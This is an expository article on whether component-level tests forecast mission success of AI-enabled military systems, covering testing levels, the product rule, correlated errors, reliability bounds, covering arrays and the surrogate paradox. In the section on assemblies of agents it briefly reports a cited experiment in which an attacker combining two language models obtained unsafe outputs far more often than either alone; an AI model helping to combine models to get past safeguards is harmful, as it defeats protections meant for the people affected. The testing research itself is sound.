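# Whether low-level tests predict the mission success of AI-enabled systems

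## The levels of testing and the claim to be tested

In test and evaluation, engineers gather evidence about how a system behaves and judge whether it is fit for its job. Machine learning has made this harder because a program that learned its procedure from examples can react to small changes in its input in ways nobody foresaw. Testers respond by running many cheap tests on the parts, but they can afford only a few on the whole system doing its real work.

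A low-level test examines one component or one short task separately from the full mission. A mission succeeds when the complete system, with its operators and in its working environment, achieves the purpose its owners fielded it for. A low-level result becomes an early-warning indicator when people use it to forecast mission success or failure while they can still change the system. Whether such forecasts are accurate is an empirical question.

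### From algorithm to constellation

Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, work through the problem using an illustrative network of satellites that searches the sea for unusual shipping and tracks what it finds. (The "agents" in the title are autonomous machines such as satellites. The word now more often means a language model with software that lets it take repeated actions, use tools and keep memory.) Their framework has three levels of test.

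The lowest level of testing covers the algorithm, for instance an image classifier that determines whether a patch of ocean contains a ship. The inputs can be stored pictures with known answers, and a computer scores the results. Each test takes a fraction of a second of computing time, so a tester can cover every sea state and ship type in the archive and repeat all the tests after each change to the code.

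The next level up is the satellite, where the classifier gets its pictures from a lens and a camera that wear out, and runs on a processor with limited power. A tester needs the hardware or a good simulation of it, plus a scene for the camera to photograph. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) describes a demonstration of how these parts can affect the classifier. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center, a group of universities that does research for the US Department of Defense, built a virtual detection system out of a lens, a camera and a classifier. The classifier's performance changed when the team damaged pixels, dimmed the image, or doubled or halved the resolution. Nobody had calibrated the virtual parts against a real sensor, so the demonstration doesn't show how large the effect would be in orbit.

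The top level is the constellation with its ground operators. The test is whether the whole network finds the unusual ship and keeps track of it. Each satellite has to pass tracking of the ship to the next, and the operators have to read the alerts and decide which ones deserve attention. The test uses real or staged ships, real weather and trained staff. An exercise takes as long as a ship takes to cross the water, and cloud can spoil it.

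Lanus and colleagues reduce the number of test points as fidelity rises, where fidelity is how closely the system and surroundings in a test resemble the real ones. One reason is price, and the number of possible combinations adds to the problem. Suppose ten things about a mission can vary, such as cloud cover, ship size and the number of working satellites, and each has three settings. That makes 59,049 combinations. A computer that tests one per second would finish in under 17 hours, but the network's owners, running one exercise a day, would need more than 160 years. They also couldn't arrange most of the combinations, because they can't control the weather.

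The gap between the number of simulated and live trials is as wide in practice as in the invented example. Simulation that runs faster than real time can examine trillions of scenarios, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). The 412th Test Wing, which handles flight testing for the US Air Force at Edwards Air Force Base, flies a little over 1,900 test missions a year, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). A single programme gets a small share of those. Chance can strongly affect the results of such small samples. For example, a system that fails one mission in four has about a 6% chance of getting through ten trials without a failure.

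### Developmental and operational testing

Military organisations also divide testing by its purpose. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specification. In operational testing, representative users try to accomplish the mission with the system in realistic conditions. The National Academies describe these as traditionally separate phases for aircraft. A design that failed developmental testing went back to the engineers. A design that passed moved on to operational testing, and returned to the developmental stage if it failed there.

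The division between developmental and operational testing does not match the three levels exactly. A test of a complete autonomous vehicle on a closed track, where the test team plans every stimulus, is still developmental. The top level of the satellite example comes close to operational testing because it includes operators with a mission to carry out.

The National Academies conclude that the clean split, which worked well for the Air Force for about 70 years, fails for AI. A fielded model will meet conditions absent from its training data. Its owners then have to retrain it, and the retrained model needs testing on both the old and new conditions. A component score therefore applies to one version of the model, while the mission may depend on a different one.

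It is also hard to gather the records needed to compare component scores with mission outcomes. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) points out that contractors, developmental testers and operational testers work for different organisations, with different objectives and at different levels of fidelity. The contractor's early results are often proprietary and never reach the government.

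### The study that Lanus and colleagues proposed

In their closing paragraph, Lanus and colleagues propose future research on how much of the variance in success and failure their framework captures, and on whether task-level results predict mission success. They report no data on either question.

Capturing variance in mission outcomes is easy to confuse with predicting them. Variance is the spread in outcomes, with some missions succeeding and others failing. A framework captures some of it if outcomes correlate with factors the framework records, such as the version of the algorithm, the state of each satellite or the weather. This can be established after the missions are over. Prediction is harder because it can use only what was known before the mission. For example, if storms cause half of the failures, records of the weather during each mission capture much of the variance, but a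 classifier score from the previous spring does not help predict those failures.

A year earlier, a group that included Andrew Lang, one of the nine authors according to the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), studied satellites that detect and track fire plumes. SERC's *Performance Measures for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents in Satellite Systems* (2020) has separate performance measures for the individual satellite and for the mission, but leaves mapping a satellite's abilities back to mission performance for future work.

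Laura Freeman and Jitesh Panchal, two more of the nine, joined Seif and colleagues in arguing that testers should treat results from every stage as one body of evidence. They write that testers must therefore determine what each model or test shows about the eventual system's operational performance. The article is a perspective illustrated with drone video, and it does not compare test results with mission outcomes.

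Freeman also led the Acquisition Innovation Research Center project that went furthest towards working out the cost of mixing different kinds of test. A team there wrote a procedure that picks the next test by weighing its cost against how much it should reduce uncertainty about whether a system meets its requirements. They tried it on the vision system of a simulated self-driving car. The procedure reached the target level of certainty with 17 tests, most of them cheap, at a total computing cost of 1.61 units. Using only the most realistic simulation took 10 tests and cost 4.34 units. Cheap tests can therefore save money, but the tester must supply the probability that the outcome of each kind of test represents the system's real performance. The 2021 proposal set out to measure something close to that probability. The saving is real only if the probability is right, and all the tests in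 this demonstration were simulations.

No published study by the nine authors is known to carry out the proposal. Lanus's list of publications, on the site *Data Assurance for AI Test and Evaluation*, runs into late 2025 and has no title that indicates such a study. Much of the later work on the list concerns datasets, in particular whether training and test data cover the conditions a model will meet. Titles alone are weak evidence that no such study exists, and a co-author may have pursued the idea elsewhere.

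### Three claims that people run together

"Low-level tests predict mission success" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

The *warning claim* is that failure in a low-level test makes mission failure likely. The *assurance claim* is that success in low-level tests makes mission success likely. The *ranking claim* is that, among competing systems, those with better low-level scores will do better on the mission.

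In its strictest form, the warning claim is that passing the test is necessary for mission success, and the assurance claim is that passing is sufficient. Neither implies the other. In an invented example, ten of 100 versions of a system fail the low-level test, and nine of those ten fail the mission. The other 90 pass the test, but 45 of them also fail the mission. A failed test is then an excellent reason to stop and make repairs, but a pass is very weak evidence of mission success, since it lowers the chance of mission failure only from 54% to 50%. Of the 54 versions that fail the mission, only nine had failed the test.

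The warning claim can be wrong when other parts of a system compensate for a component's failure. If a classifier misses a ship in one satellite's images, the mission can still succeed if the next satellite detects the ship an hour later. Operators can also compensate for a component's failure. A programme that halted for every component failure would spend a lot of money on faults that don't cause the complete system to fail.

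The assurance claim can fail in more ways, because everything outside the test also has to work. Suppose the classifier correctly identifies 99% of empty patches of sea. If the network inspects 100,000 empty patches a day, the operators receive 1,000 false alerts. They may stop reading the alerts, even though every component has met its specification.

Software testing offers some support for this worry. *Understanding the Complexity and Its Impact on Testing in ML-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that tests of the interactions between components make up no more than 15% of the test cases in Rasa, a machine-learning system. Yet these tests can catch more deliberately planted faults than tests of single components, because many of the faults do not show up at the lower levels. This result comes from planted faults in one piece of software and does not measure mission success, but it suggests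 that passing every component test is weak grounds for confidence.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified assumptions behind them. One is that a component's behaviour in testing still indicates how it will behave inside a larger system. They divide AI agents into levels much like those of the satellite example: the model, the agent built around it, and the deployed system of several agents and their operators. They argue that the assumption is less reliable for agents because each output becomes the next input, so variation in a single answer has different effects over a chain of steps. An agent that keeps memories is also not the same system from one week to the next, and two agents can each produce a valid plan, yet those plans can conflict. Their account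 of these mechanisms is plausible, but it rests on documents and interviews, and they did not measure how often component results mislead.

The ranking claim is in one respect the least demanding. If every competing network performs 20 points worse at sea than in the laboratory, the laboratory scores are useless as forecasts but still rank the networks correctly, which is all a buyer who must choose one of them needs. However, the ranking can also fail while the other two claims hold. A minimum score might separate hopeless systems from adequate ones very well, but differences above that minimum might not predict mission success, because among adequate systems it depends on the handover between satellites or the training of the operators.

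### What the US guidebooks ask of testers

The Department of Defense issued two guidebooks on developmental testing in 2025. The February volume, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, covers AI-enabled systems in general. For AI that follows rules written by people, the department sees no unique challenge in inferring the system's behaviour from a component's behaviour. For machine learning, it lists reasons why results from particular tests are hard to generalise, among them unpredictable outputs, opaque models and rapid changes of configuration. It advises involving testers from the start of development, continuing to evaluate with the mission in view as the model changes, and adding mathematical proofs of behaviour where engineers can produce them.

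The September volume, on autonomous systems, gives a more definite procedure for using evidence from different levels. The Department of Defense recommends that testers start with large batches of cheap experiments on single AI components, such as a target detector and the camera that feeds it. They should use the results to find the limits of performance, drop the conditions where the component will obviously fail or easily succeed, and reserve the few realistic tests for the remaining conditions. Then they add components and repeat the process until they are testing the entire system in operational conditions. Finally, they combine everything into a single assurance argument, a reasoned case that the evidence justifies certifying the system. The department says integration testing is "necessary but not sufficient" for detecting all the behaviour that may emerge in operation.

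This is sensible engineering, but it will not by itself show whether low-level results predict mission success. Testers who drop the conditions where a component easily succeeds are relying on the assurance claim, and they remove tests that could prove it wrong. When realistic tests contradict low-level ones, the Department of Defense says the usual cause is a flaw in the assumptions or models behind the low-level tests, which testers should fix. After the fix, the two agree at least partly because testers adjusted one to fit the other. A fair assessment of the predictions would have to use the low-level results from before the realistic test.

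## How component results combine into a mission forecast

Forecasting a mission from component tests requires a rule for combining the results. The simplest is the product rule, which multiplies the success rates of the steps. Suppose a mission has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds 95% of the time. If the steps fail independently, the chance of completing the first two is 95% of 95%, or about 90%, and the chance of completing all 20 is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of completing all 20 is 82%.

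A four-point difference in each step's success rate therefore changes the mission's success rate by 46 points, so small errors in the step results become large errors in the forecast. Such errors are easy to make because a step that succeeds 95% of the time has a 21% chance of passing 30 tests in a row, and a tester may then conclude that the step is much more reliable than it is.

### What the product rule leaves out

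The product rule is a shortcut for a formula that holds for any mission that needs every step. For three steps, the formula is

$$P(\text{all succeed}) = P(1) \times P(2 \mid 1) \times P(3 \mid 1, 2)$$

where $P(2 \mid 1)$ is the chance that step 2 succeeds in missions where step 1 has succeeded. A tester using the product rule replaces each of these chances with the step's success rate in a separate test. The forecast is right if each step does as well after a run of successes as it did alone. It is too high if, for example, the early steps drain a battery that the later steps need.

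The formula also shows which low-level tests are worth running. A mission that needs every step fails at the first error, so the system's performance after that error does not affect the forecast. The tester needs to know how each step performs when it starts from the state left by successful earlier steps. In the satellite network, that means testing the second satellite on tracks the first one actually produced, including the rough ones that still counted as successes.

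The list of steps also has to be complete. A British defence standard, *Reliability of a Series System* (1978), covers systems that need all their components to work. Under it, testers multiply the reliabilities of the sub-systems and treat every interface between them as 100% reliable. In the satellite network, the interfaces include the handover between satellites and the screen on which operators read the alerts. These are likely places for the mission to fail, but the forecast leaves them out.

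Testers can also get the forecast wrong by using one average success rate for every step. Suppose a mission has 20 steps, of which 18 never fail and two fail half the time. The average success rate is 95%, which gives a forecast of about 36% when applied to all 20 steps. Multiplying the 20 separate rates gives the correct figure, 25%.

### Missions of uneven difficulty

Differences between missions have the opposite effect. Suppose that 90% of missions are easy, with steps that succeed 99% of the time, and 10% are hard, with steps that succeed 59% of the time. The average success rate over all steps is still 95%. The easy missions succeed 82% of the time and the hard ones almost never, so about 74% of all missions succeed. The product rule's forecast of 36% was too low because most of the errors fall in a few missions that would have failed with fewer errors, which leaves more of the other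 missions error-free.

This happens whenever difficulty varies between missions and the steps are otherwise independent. If $p$ is the step success rate in a given mission, the average of $p^{20}$ is always at least as large as the 20th power of the average of $p$. A tester can avoid the error by estimating success separately for easy and hard conditions. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of how the US military tests for reliability, similarly recommends reporting two estimates for equipment that fails often in heat and rarely at normal temperatures, because a pooled figure hides the difference.

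Separate estimates for each condition are useful only if the tester also knows how often missions will encounter that condition. If hard missions became 30% of the total, success would fall from 74% to 57% even if no component changed.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the classical limits on mission success when nobody knows how the errors are distributed, which show how far wrong the product rule can be. Mission success can be no higher than the success rate of the weakest step, and no lower than 100% minus the sum of all the steps' failure rates. For 20 steps at 95%, the range is 0% to 95%. Mission success is 0% if every mission contains exactly one error, and 95% if all the errors fall in the same 5% of missions.

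For 20 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, the mission success rate can range only from 80% to 99%. If the step rates hold in the mission, the product rule's forecast of 82% is at most two points too high. Step results are therefore much more informative about the mission when the steps almost never fail. At 95% per step, the tester also needs to know which errors occur together.

### Whether correlated errors make success rarer

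Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that correlation between errors makes long tasks harder than the product rule predicts. They ran ten language models as agents on 396 tasks, sorted by how long a person would need for them. Average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest, and some models' success fell faster than the rule predicted. They attribute the faster drop to positive correlation between errors, because an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it.

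This kind of persistence makes complete success more common if the average success rate per step stays the same. Suppose that an agent gets 99% of steps right after a correct step but only 19% right after an error. Over a long run, it gets 95% of steps right. Its chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 78%, more than double the 36% that the product rule gives. Errors were also correlated in the example with easy and hard missions, and the success rate there was also higher than the product rule gives.

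In *Lecture 12* of a University of Oslo course, Huseby and Dahl state a general theorem that a series system is at least as reliable as the product of its components' reliabilities if the components' lifetimes are "associated", a strong form of positive dependence. For two components, Bhardwaj and colleagues show that the difference between the system's reliability and that product equals the covariance between the two successes, a measure of how much they occur together.

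The strong form of dependence matters when a mission has more than two steps, because success can in principle be rarer than the product rule predicts even when every pair of steps is positively correlated. For example, three steps with slight positive pairwise correlations can each succeed 60% of the time but all succeed together in only 14% of missions, compared with 22% under the product rule. An agent that stays confused once it becomes confused does not produce this pattern.

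Some models did worse than Khanal and colleagues predicted. They forecast a model's success rate on medium tasks by squaring its success rate on short tasks, and on long tasks by raising it to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B, they predicted 33% on long tasks and observed 22%. But the long tasks were different tasks from the short ones. An hour-long programming job may contain harder steps than four short jobs, in which case the success rate would fall faster than forecast even if the results of the steps were uncorrelated.

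They also report that one model, GLM-4.5 Air, failed before finishing the first part of the task in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on the longest. They read this as a sign of correlated errors. Harder steps are a simpler explanation, because an agent still on the first part has made few earlier errors that could correlate with its next one. The shortfall is also not general. By their own fourth-power rule, eight of the ten models did better than predicted on long tasks, although six did worse on medium ones.

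### Repair and backup

In all these examples, one error ends the mission. In practice, operators and software repair some of their errors. If they notice and repair 80% of them in time, a step that goes wrong 5% of the time ends the mission only 1% of the time, and mission success rises from 36% to 82%. If they repair half the errors, it rises to 60%. To reach 90% mission success, they would have to repair about nine errors in ten.

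The repair rate thus influences the mission as much as the component's own score does, but an isolated component test usually doesn't measure it. A tester could measure it by planting errors in a working system and counting how many the operators or the software correct. Some tests already include repair, because the system gets several attempts before anyone scores the result. Adjusting those results for repair would count the same repairs twice.

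Backups could bring even larger gains. If a unit fails 5% of the time and an identical backup fails independently, both fail only 0.25% of the time. With a backup for every step, the 20-step mission would succeed 95% of the time.

But identical units tend to share faults. Suppose that four in five of a classifier's failures come from a type of ship missing from its training data. A second copy fails on the same ships. Both copies therefore fail together about 4% of the time, and the 20-step mission succeeds 44% of the time. The backups raise the success rate by eight percentage points, whereas the tester expected 59.

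Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how large this effect can be with language models. They gave retail and financial tasks to pairs of agents that ran on the same model, Mistral Small 24B, with one agent handing its work to the other, and scored the results with fixed code. Across 6,000 missions, one agent failed 39% of the time and the other 37%. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 15% of missions, but both failed on 36%. A tester who assumed independence and treated the second agent as a backup would expect it to save more than half of the missions the first agent failed, but it would save fewer than one in ten.

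The handover may have caused some of those joint failures, because a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. But when agents on the same model worked separately on the same mission and never saw each other's output, both still failed on about 84% of the missions where either failed. Replacing one agent in the handover experiment with a different company's model lowered the corresponding share from 90% to 79%. Using a different model as the backup therefore helped, but most of the overlap remained, perhaps because some missions are hard for both models.

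The same overlap helps a mission that needs both agents. In the handover experiment with one model, both succeeded on 60% of missions, while the product rule predicted 38%. A tester who assumes independence will therefore be too pessimistic about chains of similar components and too optimistic about similar components that back each other up, and most real systems contain both arrangements.

### What flawless component tests can guarantee

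The calculations so far treat the success rates as known. In practice, a tester has a limited number of results and wants to know the lowest reliability consistent with them.

If a complete system has a true reliability of $R$, its chance of passing 30 tests out of 30 is $R^{30}$. This chance is below 5% for any reliability below 90.5%, so a system that passes all 30 tests has a 95% lower confidence bound of 90.5% on its reliability. With one failure in the 30 tests, the bound would be about 85%.

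Suppose that nobody has tested the whole system, but each of its 20 required components has passed 30 tests out of 30. Each component then has a lower bound of 90.5%. Multiplying the 20 bounds gives 14%, which is far too pessimistic because it assumes that every component is only as reliable as its lower bound and was lucky to pass all its tests.

If the components are independent, the product of their reliabilities is the reliability of the whole system. The chance that every component passes all 30 of its tests is that product raised to the 30th power, which is also the chance that the whole system passes 30 tests. The bound is therefore the same in both cases, 90.5%, however many components there are. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) gives an example with unequal numbers of tests, in which one component passes six out of six and another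 passes eight out of eight. At 90% confidence, the bound for the pair is 68%, the same as if the whole system had been tested six times and passed every time. Combining separate bounds for the two components gives only 42%.

For a series system, the result depends very little on whether the components fail independently. If they might fail together in any pattern, the tester can add their failure rates instead of multiplying their success rates. With 30 flawless tests of each component, the sum is at most 10%, so the lower bound on the system's success rate drops from 90.5% to 90.0%. The trials themselves must still be independent, because running the same picture through the same classifier 30 times amounts to one test.

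*Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) uses a formula that covers any arrangement of components, including those that back each other up. The tester finds every set of components whose joint failure would bring the system down, adds up the flawless tests in each set, and takes the smallest total. At 95% confidence, the system's failure rate is at most 3 divided by that total.

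For two units that back each other up, with 30 flawless tests each, the number is 60 and the failure rate is at most 5%. The tests would give about the same limit if the two units always failed together. A tester who assumed the units failed independently would put the limit at 0.24%, about 20 times lower, and nearly all of the difference would come from that assumption.

The formula also shows where extra tests are worthwhile. In one of Bishop and Povyakalo's examples, the best plan for 20,000 tests of a five-component system gives 8,000 to the only component without a backup, 4,000 to each of three others, and none to the fifth. In a series system, the least-tested component sets the bound, so a million flawless runs of the satellite classifier don't improve the satellite network's bound if the handover has had only 30 tests. This limits how much assurance cheap tests can provide, because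 they usually cover only what is easy to test.

All of this holds only if the components fail as often in the mission as in the test. Thirty flawless laboratory tests, for example, give a bound only for missions under laboratory conditions. According to the National Research Council, it is well known that systems often appear much more reliable in developmental tests than in operational ones. Engineers can combine component, sub-system and full-system results in one model, and the council thinks this can give more precise estimates. But it warns that merging data from different conditions is very complicated and that the model must explicitly account for the differences.

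### Interaction faults and covering arrays

Components can also pass every separate test and then fail because of how they combine. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a satellite whose sensor produces a range of values that its off-the-shelf control software does not expect, which crashes the software. Neither part is faulty by its own specification. More tests of either one alone would not reveal the problem unless the tester happened to feed the software those values.

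To find such faults, testers have to try combinations. A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of a few factors appears at least once. The table shows one for three factors with two settings each.

| Test | Sky | Ship | Link to ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Large | Direct |
| 2 | Clear | Small | Relayed |
| 3 | Cloudy | Large | Relayed |
| 4 | Cloudy | Small | Direct |

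These four tests cover every pair of settings without running all eight possible combinations. If small ships under cloud always cause a failure, test 4 will show it. The share of combinations that must be tested shrinks as factors are added, because the number of tests rises only with the logarithm of the number of factors. For the ten factors that gave 59,049 combinations, 15 well-chosen tests can cover every pair.

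The four tests would miss a fault that needs a cloudy sky, a small ship and a relayed link all at once. If only test 4 fails, the cause could be cloud with a small ship, cloud with a direct link, or a small ship with a direct link, and the tester needs further tests to find out which. The guarantee also covers only factors that the tester thought of, and a continuous quantity such as cloud cover has to be reduced to a few fixed settings.

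AI systems whose output varies from run to run pose a further problem. A covering array ensures that the dangerous combination occurs in a test, but a combination that causes failure one time in ten will usually pass a single test. The tester therefore has to run every row repeatedly.

The share of tests passed does not forecast the share of missions that will succeed, because a covering array gives rare combinations far more weight than they have in real missions. A failed test can reveal a fault that needs repair, but to estimate mission success the tester would need to know how often each combination occurs in missions.

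### Assemblies of AI agents

Richard and colleagues raise doubts about AI agents in military command and control, starting from ordinary engineering practice, in which testers reuse evidence from the level below and test only what is new at each level. This works only if component behaviour carries over from the test to the system, and if testers can work out the system's behaviour from its components and their specified interactions. The product rule depends on the same conditions, since it requires step rates that hold in the mission and a complete list of interfaces.

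They argue that assemblies of agents violate both conditions. Engineers specify an ordinary interface in advance, so they can test each side against the specification. The interface between two agents, however, is often text that one agent writes during the mission and the other interprets, so the second agent's inputs may differ from anything in its tests.

Interactions between agents can produce behaviour that testers cannot trace to any single agent. Plans that are valid separately can conflict, for instance when the agents planning supplies, strikes and surveillance each assume different positions for the same forces. An error can spread from agent to agent and look more trustworthy each time another agent repeats it. How developers connect the agents can affect the outcome about as much as the choice of model, so tests of the model cover only part of the system.

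Two components can look safe in separate tests and be unsafe together. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who used two language models together obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The misuse was deliberate, and accidental failures in a military headquarters may be less common.

Testing the complete system does not automatically solve the problem, because results vary from run to run. In another cited study, seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had effects smaller than this normal variation, so a few system tests would not show whether such a design helped.

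Their wider argument rests on 26 public documents, mostly from US, British and NATO sources, and on about a dozen interviews with experts they chose through personal relationships. They extracted the 240 testing practices from the documents. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems, and that formal documents miss much of what testers do in practice. They inferred the weaknesses of existing methods from descriptions of those methods and of AI agents.

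Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how a whole system of agents will behave. They think testers could support narrower claims once the methods mature. Testers might show that an agent is fit for a limited role under stated conditions, or that they can recognise an unsafe plan from its steps even when the final answer looks acceptable. They might also show that software blocks certain actions unless these satisfy fixed rules, or that results vary between repeated runs only within a declared range. All four claims could be true of a system that still fails its mission, for instance because it produces a safe and consistent plan too late.

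For assemblies, they recommend running the same realistic scenarios with the agents connected in different ways, and comparing the results with what tests of the individual agents predicted. The difference would directly measure how much the component forecast misses. They would also reopen the assurance case whenever an agent joins or leaves, because testing a new agent alone provides little information about the new team. They suggest using covering arrays to limit the number of scenarios, but note that this relies on most failures involving only a few interacting factors, which nobody has validated for AI agents.

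## What an early-warning indicator must show to count as validated

Testers use low-level results to rank competing systems, forecast the probability of mission success, decide when to raise an alarm, and judge whether a design change has improved a system. An indicator can be good for one use and bad for another. Fever, for example, is a good sign of illness, but a drug that lowers the fever may leave the illness untreated. The evidence for an indicator therefore has to match its intended use.

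### Ranking systems

Suppose that a buyer has two laboratory tests for four satellite networks, and later learns how often each network succeeds in its missions.

| Network | Mission success | Score on test X | Score on test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 90 | 95 |
| B | 60% | 95 | 90 |
| C | 50% | 85 | 80 |
| D | 20% | 80 | 85 |

Test X puts systems A and B in the wrong order, and test Y puts C and D in the wrong order. Both tests have a rank correlation of 0.8 with mission success, on a scale from 1 for identical orders to -1 for opposite ones, because each swaps one pair of neighbours. But a buyer who uses test X to choose between A and B loses two points of mission success, while a buyer who uses test Y to choose between C and D loses 30.

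Mean maximum rank violation measures the size of such mistakes, so a lower value is better. For each system, the tester finds the largest gap in real success between it and any system that the test ranks wrongly against it, then averages these gaps over all the systems. For test X the gaps are 2, 2, 0 and 0 points, which average 1 point, or 0.01. For test Y the average is 15 points, or 0.15.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores and the success rates follow a straight line. It is 0.88 for test X and 0.51 for test Y. A high correlation does not show that the scores match the success rates. If three systems score 90, 80 and 70 and succeed in 45%, 40% and 35% of missions, the Pearson correlation is a perfect 1, although every score is double the success rate. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which compares robot-control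 programs in simulators and on a physical robot, therefore overstates what the measure shows when it describes it as capturing the calibration of scores.

The measures also give conflicting results on real data. One simulator in that comparison had a higher rank correlation when the researchers changed the appearance of the scene (0.7) than when they moved the objects (0.3), but its mean maximum rank violation was also higher, which is worse (0.102 versus 0.056). *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.911 and a violation of 0.018 for another simulator. Both studies compared only five kinds of program, and a random ordering of five systems reaches a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

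### Forecasting a probability

A manager deciding whether one system is ready needs to know its chance of success. Forecasts of that chance are calibrated if missions succeed about as often as predicted, so that about seven of ten missions given a 70% chance succeed. Ten missions are a weak check, though, because seven or more would succeed 17% of the time even if the true success rate were only 50%.

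A test that ranks systems correctly can be badly calibrated, but the tester can correct this using the results of past missions. If networks that scored 90 in the laboratory have succeeded in 60% of their missions, the tester can forecast a 60% chance of success for the next network that scores 90. This works as long as future missions resemble the past ones.

Useful forecasts must be calibrated and also give different probabilities to missions with different prospects. If 90% of all missions succeed, a forecaster who gives every mission a 90% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone find the missions that will fail.

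### Raising an alarm

Suppose 10% of missions fail, and a low-level test flags 80% of the systems that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed. Among 1,000 systems with one mission each, the test flags 80 of the 100 that would fail and 90 of the 900 that would succeed. Only 80 of the 170 flagged systems (47%) would therefore fail. Of the 830 systems that pass the test, 20 (2.4%) still fail their missions.

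The 47% measures how well the warning claim holds for this test, and the 2.4% does the same for the assurance claim. Overall accuracy would hide both figures. The test is right for 89% of systems, but a tester who never raised an alarm would be right for about 90%.

Both figures depend on the base rate, the share of missions that fail when nobody acts on the test. The table shows the same test applied to systems of different quality.

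| Missions that fail | Alarms that are right | Passed systems that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 18% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |

If a tester validates a warning test on early prototypes, half of which fail, nearly all its alarms will be right. On a mature design, which fails less often, most of the same test's alarms would be false. A validation study should report the share of failures caught and the share of successes wrongly flagged, so that others can calculate how often an alarm would be right at their own failure rate. Those two shares may also differ for mature systems, which often fail for different reasons than prototypes do.

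Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the mission. A test that raises an alarm in March about a mission in June gives three months of lead time, which is too short if retraining and retesting the classifier takes four. Testing earlier gives more lead time, but the test then covers an older version of the system. An indicator that is accurate a week before the mission may therefore be useless a year before it, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show the difference.

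Most low-level tests give a score, and someone has to choose the threshold below which it counts as an alarm. The right threshold depends on the costs of delay and failure. If a delay always allows the team to prevent the failure, delaying is worthwhile when

$$P(\text{failure}) > \frac{\text{cost of delay}}{\text{cost of failure}}$$

If a delay costs \$2 million and a failed mission costs \$10 million, the team should delay any system with more than a 20% chance of failing. An alarm from the test above means a 47% chance of failure and a pass means 2.4%, so the team should delay after an alarm and go ahead after a pass. If a failed mission cost \$100 million instead, the limit would be 2%, and the test would be useless at its current threshold because the team should delay whatever the result.

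Raising the pass mark could make the test useful again. Suppose the test then flags 95% of failures but also 30% of successes. The table gives the total cost for 1,000 missions.

| Policy | Delays | Failures | Cost if a failure costs \$10m | Cost if a failure costs \$100m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never delay | 0 | 100 | \$1,000m | \$10,000m |
| Original threshold | 170 | 20 | \$540m | \$2,340m |
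| Cautious threshold | 365 | 5 | \$780m | \$1,230m |
| Always delay | 1,000 | 0 | \$2,000m | \$2,000m |

The original threshold is best when the consequences of failure are fairly minor, and the cautious one is best when they are very serious, even though only 26% of its alarms are correct. If engineers can fix only half of the faults behind the alarms, a delay has half the benefit, so the chance of failure must be twice as high to justify it.

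### Judging a design change

An indicator that forecasts failure well may still be a bad guide to whether a change helps. Medicine has the most developed methods for checking this, because doctors often want to judge a drug before they know how long patients will live. To do so, they use a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome.

The best-known failure of a surrogate concerned heart rhythm. Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce many extra beats, so drugs that suppressed these beats looked likely to save lives. The *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) describes a test of this idea. Researchers tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and, for 75% of them, found one that suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned the patients whose extra beats had been suppressed to receive a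 drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 7.7% of the patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 3.0% of the corresponding placebo group.

The trial included only patients whose extra heartbeats had decreased on a drug, yet two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Extra beats could still help a doctor forecast which untreated patients were in danger, but they were a very poor guide to choosing a treatment.

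The surrogate paradox is statisticians' name for cases where a treatment improves a marker, and a better marker goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways it can arise. The treatment may harm patients by a route that bypasses the marker. Some other factor may influence both the marker and the outcome, so that they move together although neither affects the other. Or the treatment may improve the marker in some patients and affect the outcome in others.

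The terms carry over to engineered systems as follows.

| Medicine | Engineered systems |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Design change |
| Patient | One mission |
| Marker or surrogate | Low-level test result |
| Patient's outcome | Mission success or failure |
| Trial | System or programme with missions before and after the change, or with and without it |

The paradox could arise in the satellite network in all three ways. A new classifier may find more ships but use so much power that the satellite has to switch off for part of each orbit. A well-run programme may have both a good classifier and good operators, so that classifier scores correlate with mission success even if the operators are the cause of that success. Or the new classifier may get better at detecting large ships, which the network already found, and worse at detecting the small ones that determine whether missions succeed.

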